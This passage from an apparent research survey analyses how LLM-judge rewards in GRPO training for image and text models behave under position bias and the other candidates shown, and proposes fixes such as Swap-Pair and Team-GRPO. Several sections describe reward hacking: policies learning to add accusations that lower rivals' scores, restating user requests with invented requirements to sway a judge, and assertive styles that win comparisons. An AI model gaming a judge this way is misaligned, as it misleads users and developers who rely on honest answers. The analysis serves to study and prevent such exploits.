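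The effect is largest in close decisions. The 32B judge's excess fell from 22.4 to 8.8 points when the contenders were the images that people had ranked first, fifth and ninth. With the original kind of contenders, the excess was 20.0 points on 100 prompts that Chang and colleagues had held back, so it wasn't limited to the first 300 prompts.

Only one closed model, Claude Opus 5.5, could be tested, and the decoys had no clear effect on its verdicts. Three decoys chosen for their effect on the 8B judge changed Claude's pick for 15.8% of prompts, but three repetitions of the same question changed it for 18.3%. With so much variation between repetitions, the test could easily have missed a moderate effect.

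### Reordering and exchanging images in a real group

To see what happens in training, Chang and colleagues had Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an image generator, produce groups of eight images for 128 prompts. The 8B judge ranked each group in one message. The researchers computed GRPO advantages from the ranks and then changed the message.

| Change to the message | Top image changes | At least one advantage changes sign |
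|---|---|---|
| None, the same message again | 0% | 0% |
| Grey image added | 21.1% | 53.1% |
| Decoy added | 29.0% | 58.9% |
| Copy of a decoy added | 28.2% | 58.9% |
| Same eight images in another order | 62.5% | 89.1% |

Reordering had by far the largest effect, changing the judge's top image in 62.5% of groups. That is closer to the 87.5% expected from random picks than to the 0% expected from a consistent judge. Much of this is position bias. The top image was in one of the last two positions in the message 55% of the time, compared with 25% for an unbiased judge. When an image's advantage changes sign, training would suppress the image in one order and reinforce it in another.

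When reordering the candidates changes which image the judge picks, people can see the difference between the two picks. On a benchmark with human ratings, the two images' ratings differed by an average of 0.48 points on a five-point scale. For comparison, the best image for a prompt is rated 0.62 points higher than a random one.

The exchange test kept seven images in place and filled the eighth slot with other images from the same generator, each of which had lost to all seven in both orders. In 43.7% of the 119 groups with at least ten such replacements, the judge's pick among the seven changed depending on which replacement it saw. When the slot held copies of one replacement instead, the pick changed in 26.1% of groups, a difference of 17.6 points. On average, about one more of the seven advantages changed sign across the replacements than across the copies. As with the decoys, these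 figures describe the effect of up to fifty exchanges per group, not the effect of one exchange.

### Why averaging over orders is not enough

The usual remedy for position bias is to show the candidates in several orders and average the results. With the four-image sets, this lowered the 8B judge's excess from 31.1 to 26.3 points, while the 32B judge's rose from 22.4 to 24.7. Averaging cancels influences that change with the order, but the decoy is present in every order, so its influence remains. In the groups of eight, averaging over eight orders reduced the excess in the exchange test from 17.6 to 11.8 points.

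Label debiasing fails for a similar reason. A judge may prefer an answer because its label is "Image 3". The PriDe method estimates this preference and subtracts it, but the correction doesn't depend on what the added image shows. PriDe left an excess of 30.8 points on the 8B judge and 24.4 on the 32B judge.

A more drastic approach is to block attention between the images. Attention is the mechanism a language model uses to combine information from different parts of its input, so the block makes the judge process each image as if it were alone. The judge still draws on all the images when it produces its answer. The excess was 1.1 times as large with the block as without it on the 8B judge, and 1.9 times as large on the 32B judge. The effect can therefore arise in the final comparison, although Chang and colleagues have not established the exact mechanism.

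Rating the images one at a time and dropping the clearly worse ones before the comparison cut the 8B judge's excess to 3.8 points. But it didn't help against decoys that scored within a point of A and B. In a GRPO group, most answers are likely to be that close in score, because they all come from the same policy.

### Two images at a time, in both orders

A pairwise judge compares only two images, so its verdict can't depend on a third, but the order of the two still matters. On 729 pairs for which people had chosen the better image, the 8B judge agreed with their choice 86.6% of the time when that image came first and 45.1% when it came second.

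If a training program has the judge compare each pair only once, this bias can make an image's reward depend on when the policy sampled it. Pref-GRPO's released code always shows the earlier-sampled image first. When Chang and colleagues used this rule with the 8B judge, the first-shown image won 62.5% of comparisons. In a group of eight, the first image sampled is shown first in all seven of its comparisons, and the last in none. If all eight were equally good, their expected rewards would fall from 0.625 for the first image to 0.375 for the last. The measured averages ran from 0.625 to 0.376.

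Swap-Pair, the method that Chang and colleagues propose, asks about each pair in both orders. It reads the judge's log-odds for an image, the logarithm of the probability that the judge picks it divided by the probability that it picks the other. Adding the log-odds from the two orders gives the *two-order margin*:

m(x, y) = log-odds for x when x comes first + log-odds for x when y comes first

Suppose the judge favours x by 0.4 in log-odds and whichever image comes first by 1.0. The message with x first gives 0.4 + 1.0 = +1.4, and the message with x second gives 0.4 − 1.0 = −0.6. Their sum is +0.8, so x wins. Pairwise ranking prompting (PRP), an older method, counts one vote per message and would produce a tie, because each image wins once. For the 8B judge, 45% of the pairs among A, B and C split this way. The sum cancels the order bias completely only if the bias shifts the log-odds by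 the same amount in both messages.

Each image's reward is its Copeland score, which is the fraction of its pairs that it wins. Each pair's margin decides the winner, and a tie counts as half a win. In training, the average reward was 0.50 at every position in the sampling order.

Chang and colleagues prove that an image which loses every pair cannot change the ranking of the others. It gives each of them one extra win, so the gaps between their win counts stay the same. Replacing it with another image that also loses every pair leaves all rewards and advantages unchanged. The same is true when the judge sees each pair in only one order, so the proof doesn't explain why Swap-Pair should train better than other win rates. The rewards also still depend on the group, since another image can lower an image's win rate by improving enough to beat it.

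To choose a single best image, Swap-Pair adds a rule from tournament theory. It first drops any image x if another image beats both x and every image that x beats. Adding an image therefore doesn't change the winner if the rule drops that image, even if it wins some of its comparisons. The training reward does not use this rule.

The pairwise results also show that, for this judge and generator, circular preferences rarely prevent a clear winner. In 95.7% of 256 groups of eight, one image beat all seven others. If every verdict were a coin toss, about 6% of groups would have such an image.

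Asking about all 28 pairs twice takes 56 messages per group. With the 8B judge, this took 4.93 seconds, compared with 0.22 seconds for one listwise message. A whole training step took 81.2 seconds instead of 43.6, a smaller relative increase because generating the images and updating the model took the same time under both rewards.

### Training with seven readings of one judge

Chang and colleagues trained the same image generator with seven rewards, all from the 8B judge. They did 16 training runs of 200 steps with groups of eight for each reward, and another eight runs of 600 steps for five of the rewards. They measured progress with HPSv2.1, a separate model that predicts human preferences. The table gives the share of prompts for which HPSv2.1 scored the trained model's image higher than the original model's. The last column gives this share for 992 new prompts after 200 steps.

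| Reward | Messages per group | 200 steps | 600 steps | New prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate ratings | 8 | 56.2% | – | 53.6% |
| One list | 1 | 55.0% | 58.6% | 52.0% |
| One list in eight orders | 8 | 62.1% | 67.2% | 58.0% |
| Shuffled knockouts | 21 | 60.4% | – | 56.6% |
| All pairs, one order | 28 | 62.6% | 68.1% | 58.0% |
| All pairs, both orders, votes (PRP) | 56 | 63.2% | 69.9% | 59.4% |
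| Swap-Pair | 56 | 66.4% | 74.3% | 62.4% |

After 200 steps, Swap-Pair leads the single list by 11.4 points (95% interval 7.3 to 15.5) and separate ratings by 10.2 points. The extra judging time doesn't explain its lead over the single list, because training with the list for 600 steps took 7.3 GPU-hours and reached 58.6%, while Swap-Pair reached 66.4% in 4.5 GPU-hours.

The evidence for summing log-odds instead of counting votes is weaker. Swap-Pair's lead over PRP was 3.2 points, with an interval from −0.5 to 6.9. With 24 runs of each method, the lead was 2.6 points, and the interval still included zero. Human raters chose the Swap-Pair model's image over the PRP model's in 53.1% of comparisons, which is also compatible with no difference. They chose it over the image from the model trained with one list in 58.6% of comparisons.

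Order effects seem to account for more of the single list's shortfall than candidate-set sensitivity does. Averaging over eight orders recovered 7.1 of the 11.4 points, although it left two thirds of the excess in the exchange test. Judging each pair in one order, which avoids third images, trained the model about as well as the averaged list. Separate ratings avoid both problems but did no better than one list, probably because they distinguish close images poorly. These comparisons don't isolate a single cause, since the rewards also differ in scale and in the number of judge calls. Chang and colleagues attribute the gains to each reward procedure as a whole.

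The standard deviation between runs was 5 to 6 points for most rewards, so comparisons based on a few runs can easily mislead. In the first three runs of each, for example, Swap-Pair led the single list by only 1.1 points. Swap-Pair also led on a second generator, FLUX.1-dev, with 62.7% to the single list's 53.4%. With 1,152 images per training step instead of 64, Swap-Pair reached 79.1% and the averaged list 72.4%, though over only three runs each.

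### Evidence from text

The other candidates also affect the same 8B judge's pick when it compares text. Chang and colleagues gave it 486 questions about images, each with three written answers, one of them a decoy. Its pick varied across different decoys for 45.9% of questions, and across copies of one decoy for 9.7%. The 36.2-point difference is larger than the one for images, but it comes from a single judge.

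*Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) reports a simpler test on text-only judges. Llama-3 models ranked answers A and B together with a third answer, C, and then with a different third answer, D. When the third answer came last, replacing C with D reversed the preference between A and B in 10.5% of cases for the 8B model and 7.1% for the 70B model. When it came first, the figures rose to 17.0% and 13.5%. A and B kept their places, so their positions can't explain the reversals. But the test had no counterpart to the near-copies, so some reversals may be close decisions that almost any change would flip.

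Luce's choice axiom is stricter than condition α because it requires that a third answer leave the odds between the other two unchanged. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) tested the axiom in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, using four text judges and answers from eight models. They compared groups containing two closely related models and an outsider with groups in which an unrelated model of similar strength replaced one of the related models. The closely related model took votes mainly from its relative, which raised the outsider's log-odds against that relative by 0.10, a change that would turn an even chance into 52.5%.

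Within individual prompts, where GRPO makes its comparisons, a near-copy had little effect on the odds between the other two answers for the average judge in this test. The shift was only 0.03, and the interval included zero. Two of the four judges, GPT-4.1 nano and DeepSeek V3.2, did show a clear shift of 0.12.

Models that choose from fixed lists of options show larger shifts. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) tested Jev, a model that returns a probability for each option. Every added option changed the odds between the correct option and a rival by more than they varied between repeated runs. Asking Jev a separate yes-or-no question about each option removed this effect but lowered its accuracy. *Rigel-Ladon* (2026) repeated the test on an open text encoder. Doubling the number of options multiplied the odds in favour of the correct option by 1.3 to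 1.7 for the base model and by 2.2 to 7.9 for a second version. These models don't judge free-form answers, so the numbers may not apply to judges that do.

In *J4R*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared 11 text judges on four benchmarks and found that the order of the answers changed the judges' verdicts more often when the tasks were harder. To reduce this effect, they train the judge itself with a modified GRPO. For each pair, the judge writes 16 verdicts in one order and 16 in the other. A verdict's advantage is the sum of two terms, one that compares it with all 32 verdicts and one that compares it with the 16 from its own order. The resulting 7-billion-parameter judge beat GPT-4o by 6.7% on tests of judging reasoning. It learned from pairs, so the training doesn't address the effect of a third answer.

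### Noise and bias that a policy can learn

A reward can be wrong in ways that average out and in ways that a policy can exploit. To separate them, write the reward of answer y as

r = q(y) + b(y) + e

where q(y) is the answer's quality on the reward's scale. The bias b(y) is the judge's average error for that answer over all orders and groupmates, and the noise e is whatever remains. Over many groups, e averages to zero. It makes training slower and less reliable, but it doesn't reward any particular kind of answer. A policy can raise its reward by writing answers with a higher b, even if they are no better.

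Position bias is noise if the program shuffles the answers. The reward that followed the sampling order was also noise, because an image's place in that order is unrelated to what it shows. This kind of noise still made the training results worse.

Candidate-set sensitivity can be noise or part of b. It is noise if some groupmates happen to help an answer and others happen to hurt it. If a certain style tends to win whenever the judge sees answers side by side, the gain is part of b, and neither shuffling nor averaging over orders removes it. The policy also generates the groupmates, so b can change during training. A policy might even gain from answers that distort how the judge evaluates the others.

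Tripathi and colleagues found such a style effect in pairwise judging. They rewrote the losing answer in each pair to sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering, with instructions to leave the facts unchanged. The rewritten answer won about 35% of pairwise comparisons, but it overtook the other answer in about 9% of cases when the judge scored each answer separately. A policy trained on pairwise verdicts would therefore gain more from an assertive tone than one trained on separate scores.

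Separate scoring may look more robust than it is, because it misses real differences. On answers that followed their formatting instructions equally well, the separate scores tied in 85% to 93% of cases, while pairwise judges declared a tie in 2% to 7%. But this insensitivity doesn't fully explain the apparent robustness. When Tripathi and colleagues took an answer that broke one or two of its three instructions and made it assertive, pairwise judges became much worse at recognizing the better answer, while separate scoring stayed about as accurate as before.

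Comparison can thus make a judge more sensitive to both quality and style. In the image experiments, the added sensitivity to quality seems to have mattered more. Even after 600 steps, Chang and colleagues saw no obvious sign of reward hacking. The images' colour saturation stayed within 1.4% of the original model's, and their diversity was 94% of its original level. Those measures would not detect every bias the policy might exploit.

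### What a low variance can establish

Researchers may support a reward by showing that it varies little when the judge scores the same answers again, as in the stability test of the Groupwise Ranking Reward. Low variance shows that repeated calls add little noise, but if the test keeps the order and the groupmates fixed, it doesn't measure the noise that comes from changing them. Chang and colleagues read their listwise judge's probabilities directly, so its output had no variance on repeated messages, but reordering the images changed its top pick in most groups.

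A repeat test does not detect bias either. A judge that always gave the longest answer the highest reward would have zero variance on any fixed set of answers. Repeating the test with the answers in other orders and with different answers in the group would reveal more of the noise, but it would still not reveal this judge's bias toward length.

Stability has to be checked alongside accuracy, because a stable judge can still choose poorly. When a judge rates each image separately, reordering the images or replacing one can't change the ratings of the others. But on a benchmark with nine images per prompt, picking the highest-rated image captured only 31.0% of the gain in human ratings that a perfect choice would bring over a random one. The single list captured 27.6%, despite its instability, and Swap-Pair captured 38.0%.

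## When an answer gains by lowering the scores of others

Suppose a listwise judge scores four equally good replies to the customer with the late parcel at 6 out of 10 each. Then one reply is changed to include a sentence claiming that other replies to this complaint misstate the refund rule, and the judge lowers the other three scores to 5 because of that claim. The changed reply still scores 6, but the group mean falls to 5.25, so that reply's Dr. GRPO advantage rises from 0 to +0.75. Training would now make the claim more likely, although no reply got better.

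### Own value and externality

Gao and colleagues separate an answer's effect on its own reward from its effect on its groupmates' rewards. Their analysis covers any reward that depends on the answer and its groupmates but not on their order. A listwise judge with position bias meets this condition only if the program shuffles the answers.

The *own value* of an answer y is the reward it can expect for itself, averaged over the groupmates that the policy might sample. Its *externality* is the total reward that those K − 1 groupmates can expect when y is in the group:

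own(y) = E[r₁ | y₁ = y]

ext(y) = E[r₂ + … + r_K | y₁ = y]

With a pointwise judge, the externality is the same for every answer, so it has no effect on the expected update. It can vary between answers when the judge is listwise, as it does for the accusing reply.

The RLOO advantage of y is its own reward minus the sum of the other rewards divided by K − 1. Averaged over all groups that contain y, this is

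own(y) − ext(y)/(K − 1)

The GRPO advantage before division by the standard deviation differs only by a constant factor. So an answer gets credit for its own reward and, with a smaller weight, for any reduction in its groupmates' rewards.

An update that raised the group's average reward would treat the groupmates differently. If the policy writes y more often, the average changes through the reward of y and through the rewards of the answers sampled alongside it, and both count in full. The correct credit is therefore own(y) + ext(y). Gao and colleagues put all these cases into one formula, in which only the weight α differs:

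E[(own(y) + α · ext(y)) · ∇ log π(y)]

| Update | α |
|---|---|
| Gradient of the group's average reward | +1 |
| Baseline that the answer cannot affect, such as the average reward on other prompts | 0 |
| GRPO without division, and RLOO | −1/(K − 1) |

The formula also describes a game in which each answer is a player. With α = +1, all players share the group's total reward, so they form a team. With α = 0, each player's payoff is only its own reward. Under GRPO, a player's payoff is its reward minus the average reward of the others. Gao and colleagues call GRPO a tournament because these payoffs always sum to zero. They argue that a designer might reasonably want either of the first two games, but would never want to raise an answer's payoff for lowering the rewards of the other answers in its group.

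### What a listwise judge's scores would reward

With a listwise judge that gives scores, an answer can earn as much credit by lowering its groupmates' scores as by raising its own. Suppose some feature of an answer lowers every groupmate's score by d and leaves the answer's own score unchanged. The externality falls by (K − 1)d, and multiplying by −1/(K − 1) gives a credit of +d. For any group size, this is the same credit the answer would earn by raising its own score by d with no effect on the others. This result follows from the algebra, but nobody appears to have observed it in a trained model.

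The two features also earn the same credit within every group, not just on average. Suppose four replies would each score 6, and n of them contain the accusation, which lowers the score of each of the other three replies by one point. A reply with the accusation then loses n − 1 points, and a reply without it loses n. The first two score columns show the resulting scores, and the next two show the scores if the n replies had each improved by one point instead.

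| Replies with the feature | Accusation: with / without | Mean | Improvement: with / without | Mean | Dr. GRPO advantage in both cases: with / without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – / 6 | 6.00 | – / 6 | 6.00 | – / 0 |
| 1 | 6 / 5 | 5.25 | 7 / 6 | 6.25 | +0.75 / −0.25 |
| 2 | 5 / 4 | 4.50 | 7 / 6 | 6.50 | +0.50 / −0.50 |
| 3 | 4 / 3 | 3.75 | 7 / 6 | 6.75 | +0.25 / −0.75 |
| 4 | 3 / – | 3.00 | 7 / – | 7.00 | 0 / – |

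In each row, all four scores are n points lower in the accusation case than in the improvement case. Subtracting the group mean removes that difference, so the advantages are identical. The original GRPO formula also gives the same advantages in both cases, because shifting every score by the same amount leaves the standard deviation unchanged.

Training would therefore spread the accusation as readily as a real improvement. Once all four replies include it, none has an advantage over the others, and the average score has fallen from 6 to 3. A single reply that dropped the accusation would then get a negative advantage, as the row with three accusers shows, so the policy would have no incentive to stop making it.

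The accusation could spread even if it made a reply worse. Suppose the judge finds it unprofessional and lowers the score of the reply that carries it by half a point, but still lowers each groupmate's score by a full point. The net credit is −0.5 + 1 = +0.5. When all four replies carry it, each scores 6 − 0.5 − 3 = 2.5. Training could also make the opposite error. A feature that raised an answer's own score by 1 and every groupmate's by 1.5 would get a credit of −0.5, and training would suppress it although every score had gone up.

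The policy harms the customer by learning to add a useless sentence, the accusation, to its replies. It may also learn less about what the customer needs. For example, if correcting the refund rule raises a reply's own score by half a point, the accusation earns twice as much credit as the correction. The lower score from the judge doesn't in itself harm the customer, who reads one reply and never sees the score.

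### Conditions for the effect

The effect requires joint scoring, in which the judge reads the answers together and gives each a score that can rise or fall independently of the others. OpenPipe's *RULER*, a general-purpose reward function for training agents, works this way. A judge reads all the attempts in a group and scores each from 0 to 1, and the program passes these scores directly to GRPO. OpenPipe recommends groups of 4 to 8 because very large groups can confuse the judge. It justifies the design on the grounds that GRPO normalizes scores within the group, so only relative standing matters. But this also means that lowering the other answers' scores helps an answer as much as raising its own. A pairwise judge that scores both answers would create the same incentive if the program averaged the scores instead of counting wins.

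The feature must also work without the policy seeing the other answers in the group, because the policy writes each answer separately. An answer can't rebut a specific point in another answer, but it can make a general accusation or invent a standard that most answers fail to meet. The other answers come from the same policy, so their usual weaknesses are predictable, and training can adapt the feature to them. The policy also has to produce the feature by chance before training can reinforce it. Finally, the other answers must score above the minimum, or the judge can't lower their scores in response to an accusation.

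A feature's credit is independent of group size only if the feature lowers each groupmate's score by the same amount in small and large groups. If it lowers a single groupmate's score by one point, its credit is 1/(K − 1), or a third of a point in a group of four and a seventh in a group of eight. Larger groups therefore reduce the incentive to lower one groupmate's score, but not the incentive to include a sentence that makes the judge stricter with everyone else.

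An answer can also lower its groupmates' scores for a good reason. If one reply quotes the shop's refund rule, the judge may notice that the other three got it wrong. A judge may also grade on a curve, so that a better reply makes the others look worse. Suppose each score is the reply's quality q minus a fraction γ of the average quality of its groupmates. An answer's own value then rises with q and its externality falls by γq, so the GRPO credit is

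q + γq/(K − 1) = (1 + γ/(K − 1)) · q

With γ = 0.5 and groups of four, this is 1.17q. Training still favors the better replies but takes slightly larger steps. The incentive is harmful only when something other than quality lowers the groupmates' scores.

### Why win rates are a special case

All-pairs win rates in a group always sum to K/2, so an answer's externality is K/2 − own(y). The GRPO credit is then K/(K − 1) times the own value, plus a constant. This is the harmless amplification already described. The same holds for ranks from a listwise judge if the rewards are always the same K numbers in some order.

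An answer can't lower its groupmates' win rates without raising its own, so it gets no separate credit for lowering them. Training still rewards making rivals look bad, because an answer wins a comparison whether the judge thinks better of it or worse of its opponent. If every answer starts accusing its rivals, the average win rate won't change, whereas the average would at least fall if the judge scored the answers jointly.

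### No measurement with language-model judges

No known experiment measures an answer's externality under a language-model judge. Gao and colleagues checked their formula by enumerating every possible group for small sets of answers with randomly generated rewards, and it held to within rounding error. Their experiments with language models used rewards for diversity and for matching a target distribution, not scores from a listwise judge.

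Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) report the closest observation in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO, using win rates from all pairwise comparisons within the group as the reward. The trained policy sometimes restated the user's request with extra requirements that its own answer met. When GPT-4.1 later compared these answers with those of other models, it tended to treat the invented requirements as the user's own, and Liu and colleagues suggest that this may lead a judge to penalize the other answer. They show examples but do not measure how much the other answer loses, and their win-rate reward could not have separated that loss from the policy's gain.

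*The Hunger Game Debate* (2025) is a more distant analogue. When its prompts told language-model agents that they were in a high-stakes, zero-sum debate, the agents became more adversarial, and their accuracy and factuality fell. Task-focused feedback from a neutral judge reduced this behavior. But these agents were reacting to a description of the contest and could read each other's arguments, while a policy in GRPO training is given neither and learns only from the advantages.

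A simple, direct test would be to take a fixed group of answers, add a candidate feature to one of them, and have the judge score the group before and after in many different orders. The change in that answer's score estimates the feature's effect on the answer's own value, and the change in the other scores estimates the feature's externality. Chang and colleagues came close to this in image experiments that replaced one member of a group, but they used ranks, which can't show an overall fall in scores.

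During training, a developer could also score a sample of the same answers one at a time. If the joint scores fell while the separate scores stayed level, answers might increasingly be lowering the scores of others. The judge might also be grading more strictly as all the answers improve, but then the separate scores should rise.

### Spite in small populations

Gao and colleagues compare GRPO to natural selection in a small population. In biology, a strategy is evolutionarily stable if a population that uses it can resist invasion by a rare alternative. *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size* (Schaffer, 1988) extended this idea from infinite to finite populations. In a finite population, an individual with a stable strategy acts to increase its own payoff and to decrease its competitors' payoffs. Schaffer calls this behavior "spiteful" and shows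 that it becomes stronger as the population shrinks.

In such a population, a strategy spreads if it does better than the rest, whether or not its payoff is high. The group in GRPO corresponds to this population.

The same fraction appears in the biological formulas. Patel, West and Biernaskie (2020), in *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite*, explain that in a population of N, an individual's relatedness to each of the others can be −1/(N − 1). Relatedness here means genetic similarity compared with the population average. Because that average includes the individual's perfect similarity to itself, everyone else falls slightly below it. Harm to someone with negative relatedness therefore counts as a benefit to the individual, just as a lower reward for a groupmate counts in an answer's favor under GRPO.

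But Patel and colleagues dispute the word "spite". A spiteful act leaves both the actor and the victim with fewer surviving offspring. An animal that harms others at random also faces less competition, and with this benefit included in their model, the harm benefits the animal overall and is therefore selfish. Their example is an animal that holds a larger territory than it needs. In their model, the favored territory size is inversely proportional to population size, because in a small population more of the benefit from reduced competition goes to the animal that caused it.

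By this definition, the accusing reply is selfish too. The change in the reply's probability corresponds to surviving offspring, and the probability rises even when the accusation lowers the reply's own score by half a point. The parallel fails on group size, because an animal in a large population can usually harm only a few of its competitors, while a reply in a joint message can affect the scores of all its competitors at once.

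### Tournament pay

The other parallel is with firms that pay workers according to their rank. Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, showed that paying by rank can be as efficient as paying for individual output if workers are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about their expected pay. But workers paid by rank can also get ahead by holding back colleagues. Lazear (1989), in *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics*, found that when pay depends on comparisons, narrowing pay differences reduces uncooperative behavior, so some narrowing is efficient.

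That remedy doesn't carry over well to GRPO. The original formula divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which cancels any uniform shrinking of the gaps between them. Without that division, the credit for lowering others' scores would shrink, but so would the credit for improving an answer. Workers may stop sabotaging colleagues when the reward no longer justifies the effort or risk. GRPO has no comparable deterrent, apart from any penalty for moving away from the starting model.

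### Team-GRPO

Gao and colleagues propose changing the baseline instead. Their method, Team-GRPO, credits an answer with its effect on the whole group. Let R(G) be the sum of the rewards in group G, and let R(G without k) be the sum when the program removes answer k and computes the remaining rewards again. The advantage is

Aₖ = R(G) − K/(K − 1) · R(G without k)

This equals K times the change in the group's mean reward that answer k causes. If only the first reply makes the accusation, the four scores add up to 6 + 5 + 5 + 5 = 21. Without that reply, the judge gives the other three a 6 each, for a total of 18, which scales to 4/3 × 18 = 24 for a group of four. The accusing reply therefore gets 21 − 24 = −3. If it had instead improved by a point, it would get 25 − 24 = +1.

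This follows the gradient of the group's average reward. The judge computes R(G without k) without reading answer k, so this term is independent of answer k and contributes nothing to the expected update. The other term, R(G), is the same for every answer in the group, so it contributes R(G) times the sum of ∇ log π(yₖ) over the group. That sum is the gradient of the log-probability of the whole group, because the answers are sampled independently. By the basic policy-gradient formula, the average contribution is the gradient of E[R(G)], which is K times the gradient of the average reward.

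When rewards are built from pairwise comparisons or distances, recomputing them without one answer takes only arithmetic, because the program can delete that answer's row and column from a table it already has. A listwise judge has to read each reduced group again, which takes K extra calls for a group of K answers. For a group of eight, that means nine calls instead of one, and the judge reads 8 + 8 × 7 = 64 answers instead of 8, slightly more than the 56 it would read to compare every pair once.

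Judge noise increases the variance further because Team-GRPO subtracts one sum of noisy scores from another. If every score carries independent noise with variance σ², the noise in an RLOO advantage has variance σ²K/(K − 1). The noise variance in a Team-GRPO advantage is 2K − 1 times as large, or 15 times for a group of eight. Gao and colleagues calculated exactly that the total variance was only 1.1 to 2.1 times that of RLOO for groups of at least four, but they used a diversity reward without judge noise.

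Team-GRPO also optimizes the wrong objective for some comparative rewards. With all-pairs win rates, it gives every answer an advantage of zero, because no answer can change the group's average. With a judge that grades on a curve, it gives a better reply a credit of only (1 − γ)q. A reply that exposes errors in the other replies by quoting the refund rule could get a negative advantage. The method suits a designer who wants high scores for the group as a whole, as with rewards for variety.

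A designer who only wants to stop rewarding answers for lowering others' scores can set α = 0. Gao and colleagues also give an estimator for this case, which takes the answer's score in the full group and subtracts the average score its groupmates receive when the judge reads them without that answer. The accusing reply gets 6 − 6 = 0, while an improved reply gets 7 − 6 = +1, and quality still earns full credit under a judge that grades on a curve. This estimator needs the same K extra calls, but if judge noise is independent, its advantages are no noisier than RLOO's. It wouldn't remove an accusation that had already spread, because it gives an answer no credit for not lowering the others' scores.

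The identity also allows a version that requires less judging. The program could split eight replies into two messages of four and use the mean score from each message as the baseline for the other. An accusation in one message can't affect the scores in the other, so α is again 0, and the judge still reads only eight replies. However, this version depends on the judge scoring the two messages consistently. If it happens to score one message a point higher overall, all four replies in that message gain a point of advantage, and the four in the other lose one.

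## How variety within the group changes the reward

If the eight replies to the customer with the late parcel differ only in a few synonyms, a judge that must rank them still puts one first and one last. Training then pushes those two apart as hard as if one were excellent and the other useless. If six of the eight are copies of one reply, the win rates mostly measure how each reply does against that one. Training also tends to make a policy's answers more alike. A common remedy is a bonus for answers that differ from the others in the group, but it loses more than half its weight under GRPO.

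### Full-strength training on near-ties

A ranking of eight replies without ties gives win rates of 7/7, 6/7 and so on down to 0. Their mean is 1/2, so the deviations are ±7/14, ±5/14, ±3/14 and ±1/14. The standard deviation is

√(2 × (7² + 5² + 3² + 1²)/(8 × 14²)) = √(168/1568) ≈ 0.327

and the advantages run from 0.5/0.327 = +1.53 down to −1.53. The quality of the replies appears nowhere in this calculation. In a group of K answers, the top advantage is √(3(K − 1)/(K + 1)), which is 1 for a group of two and 1.34 for a group of four.

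If all eight replies are equally good and the judge orders them at random, each reply's expected advantage is zero, so the group adds noise but doesn't push the policy in a wrong direction on average. Dividing by the group's standard deviation makes the squared advantages in any group with unequal rewards add up to K, the group size, so a group of near-copies gets as much weight as a group of replies that differ substantially. With separate right-or-wrong scores, a group whose answers are all right or all wrong gets zero advantages, as happened to most groups of four in one run by Nie and colleagues. A judge forced to rank those answers would have given every group full-size advantages.

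In most groups, the reward differences are partly real and partly noise. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) reports how often GRPO gives the advantage the right sign for an answer whose true reward is one standard deviation from the group mean, assuming the judge's errors are independent and normally distributed. In a group of eight, the chance is 86% when the noise is as large as the real spread, 64% when it is three times as large and 54% when it is ten times as large. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't change these signs, but it keeps the advantages at full size however unreliable they are.

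Near-ties do more harm when the judge's bias decides the order. If all eight replies state the same facts in the same tone, a slight preference for longer text can affect the reward as much as a real difference in quality would.

A pointwise judge can, however, give equal scores to answers that differ in quality. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a judge used about 20 different scores, and 67% of pairs of answers to the same prompt tied. On a matched set of pairs, asking for a direct comparison cut ties from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised the judge's effective accuracy from 60.5% to 80.6%. Many of the verdicts that replaced ties were therefore right. Chang and colleagues found a smaller gain on images. Among pairs that their 8B judge had rated less than half a point apart, comparing the images in both orders agreed with the human ranking 4.8 percentage points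 more often than the ratings did. Both tests used pairs in which one answer was known to be better, so they don't show how useful a forced verdict is when neither answer is better.

### Ties, margins and the division

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found that ties in human comparisons of models were most common when the two models were nearly equal, with a correlation of −0.575 between the tie rate and the estimated margin. A judge that may declare ties can pass this useful information on to training, but dividing rewards by the group's standard deviation can erase it. The table shows the largest advantages in a group of eight if a tie counts as half a win.

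| The judge's verdicts | GRPO | Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| A full ranking without ties | ±1.53 | ±0.50 |
| One pair decided, 27 pairs tied | ±2.00 | ±0.07 |
| All 28 pairs tied | 0 | 0 |

When the judge decides only one pair in a group of eight and ties the rest, the winner's win rate is 4/7, the loser's is 3/7 and everyone else's is 1/2. Dr. GRPO makes an appropriately small update. The original GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which is only 1/28, so the two replies get advantages larger in magnitude than those of the best and worst replies in a full ranking. Ties therefore help reliably only if the division is removed or the whole group ties.

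If the rewards are ranks, it is not enough to stop dividing by the standard deviation either. Eight evenly spaced ranks always have a standard deviation of 0.327, so removing the division only changes the step size by the same factor in every group. Removing it helps more with all-pairs win rates, because an inconsistent judge's win rates are closer together and so lead to smaller updates.

A reward can also use the margin of each comparison, for example the probability that the judge prefers one reply. Two nearly equal replies would then get about 0.5 each instead of 1 and 0. This works only if the judge's probabilities reflect real differences. Reflection's preference logits gave almost the full reward for tiny differences. Swap-Pair does compute a margin, but its training reward uses only the sign, so a narrow win counts as much as a clear one. PRP records a tie when the judge's preference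 changes with the order of the replies, and it did no better in training than Swap-Pair. Chang and colleagues divided by the standard deviation under both rewards, so their comparison gives little evidence about how ties would work without that division.

Range-GRPO discounts uncertain differences directly. Lee and colleagues use a small labelled set to turn each separate score into an interval, with midpoint cᵢ and half-width hᵢ. An answer's advantage is

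Aᵢ = (1/K) · Σ λ/(hᵢ + hⱼ + λ) · (cᵢ − cⱼ)

where the sum runs over the groupmates j, and λ sets how quickly wide intervals lose weight. If every interval shrinks to a point, this is the Dr. GRPO advantage. In their example, three answers have midpoints of 0.65, 0.53 and 0.43, and the first has the widest interval. Dr. GRPO gives the middle answer −0.007, but Range-GRPO gives it +0.002, because its loss to the uncertain first answer now counts for less than its win over the third. On reasoning benchmarks, the method beat the strongest semi-supervised alternative by 5.2% in relative terms. It needs labelled examples, and Lee and colleagues applied it to separate scores, not to pairwise verdicts.

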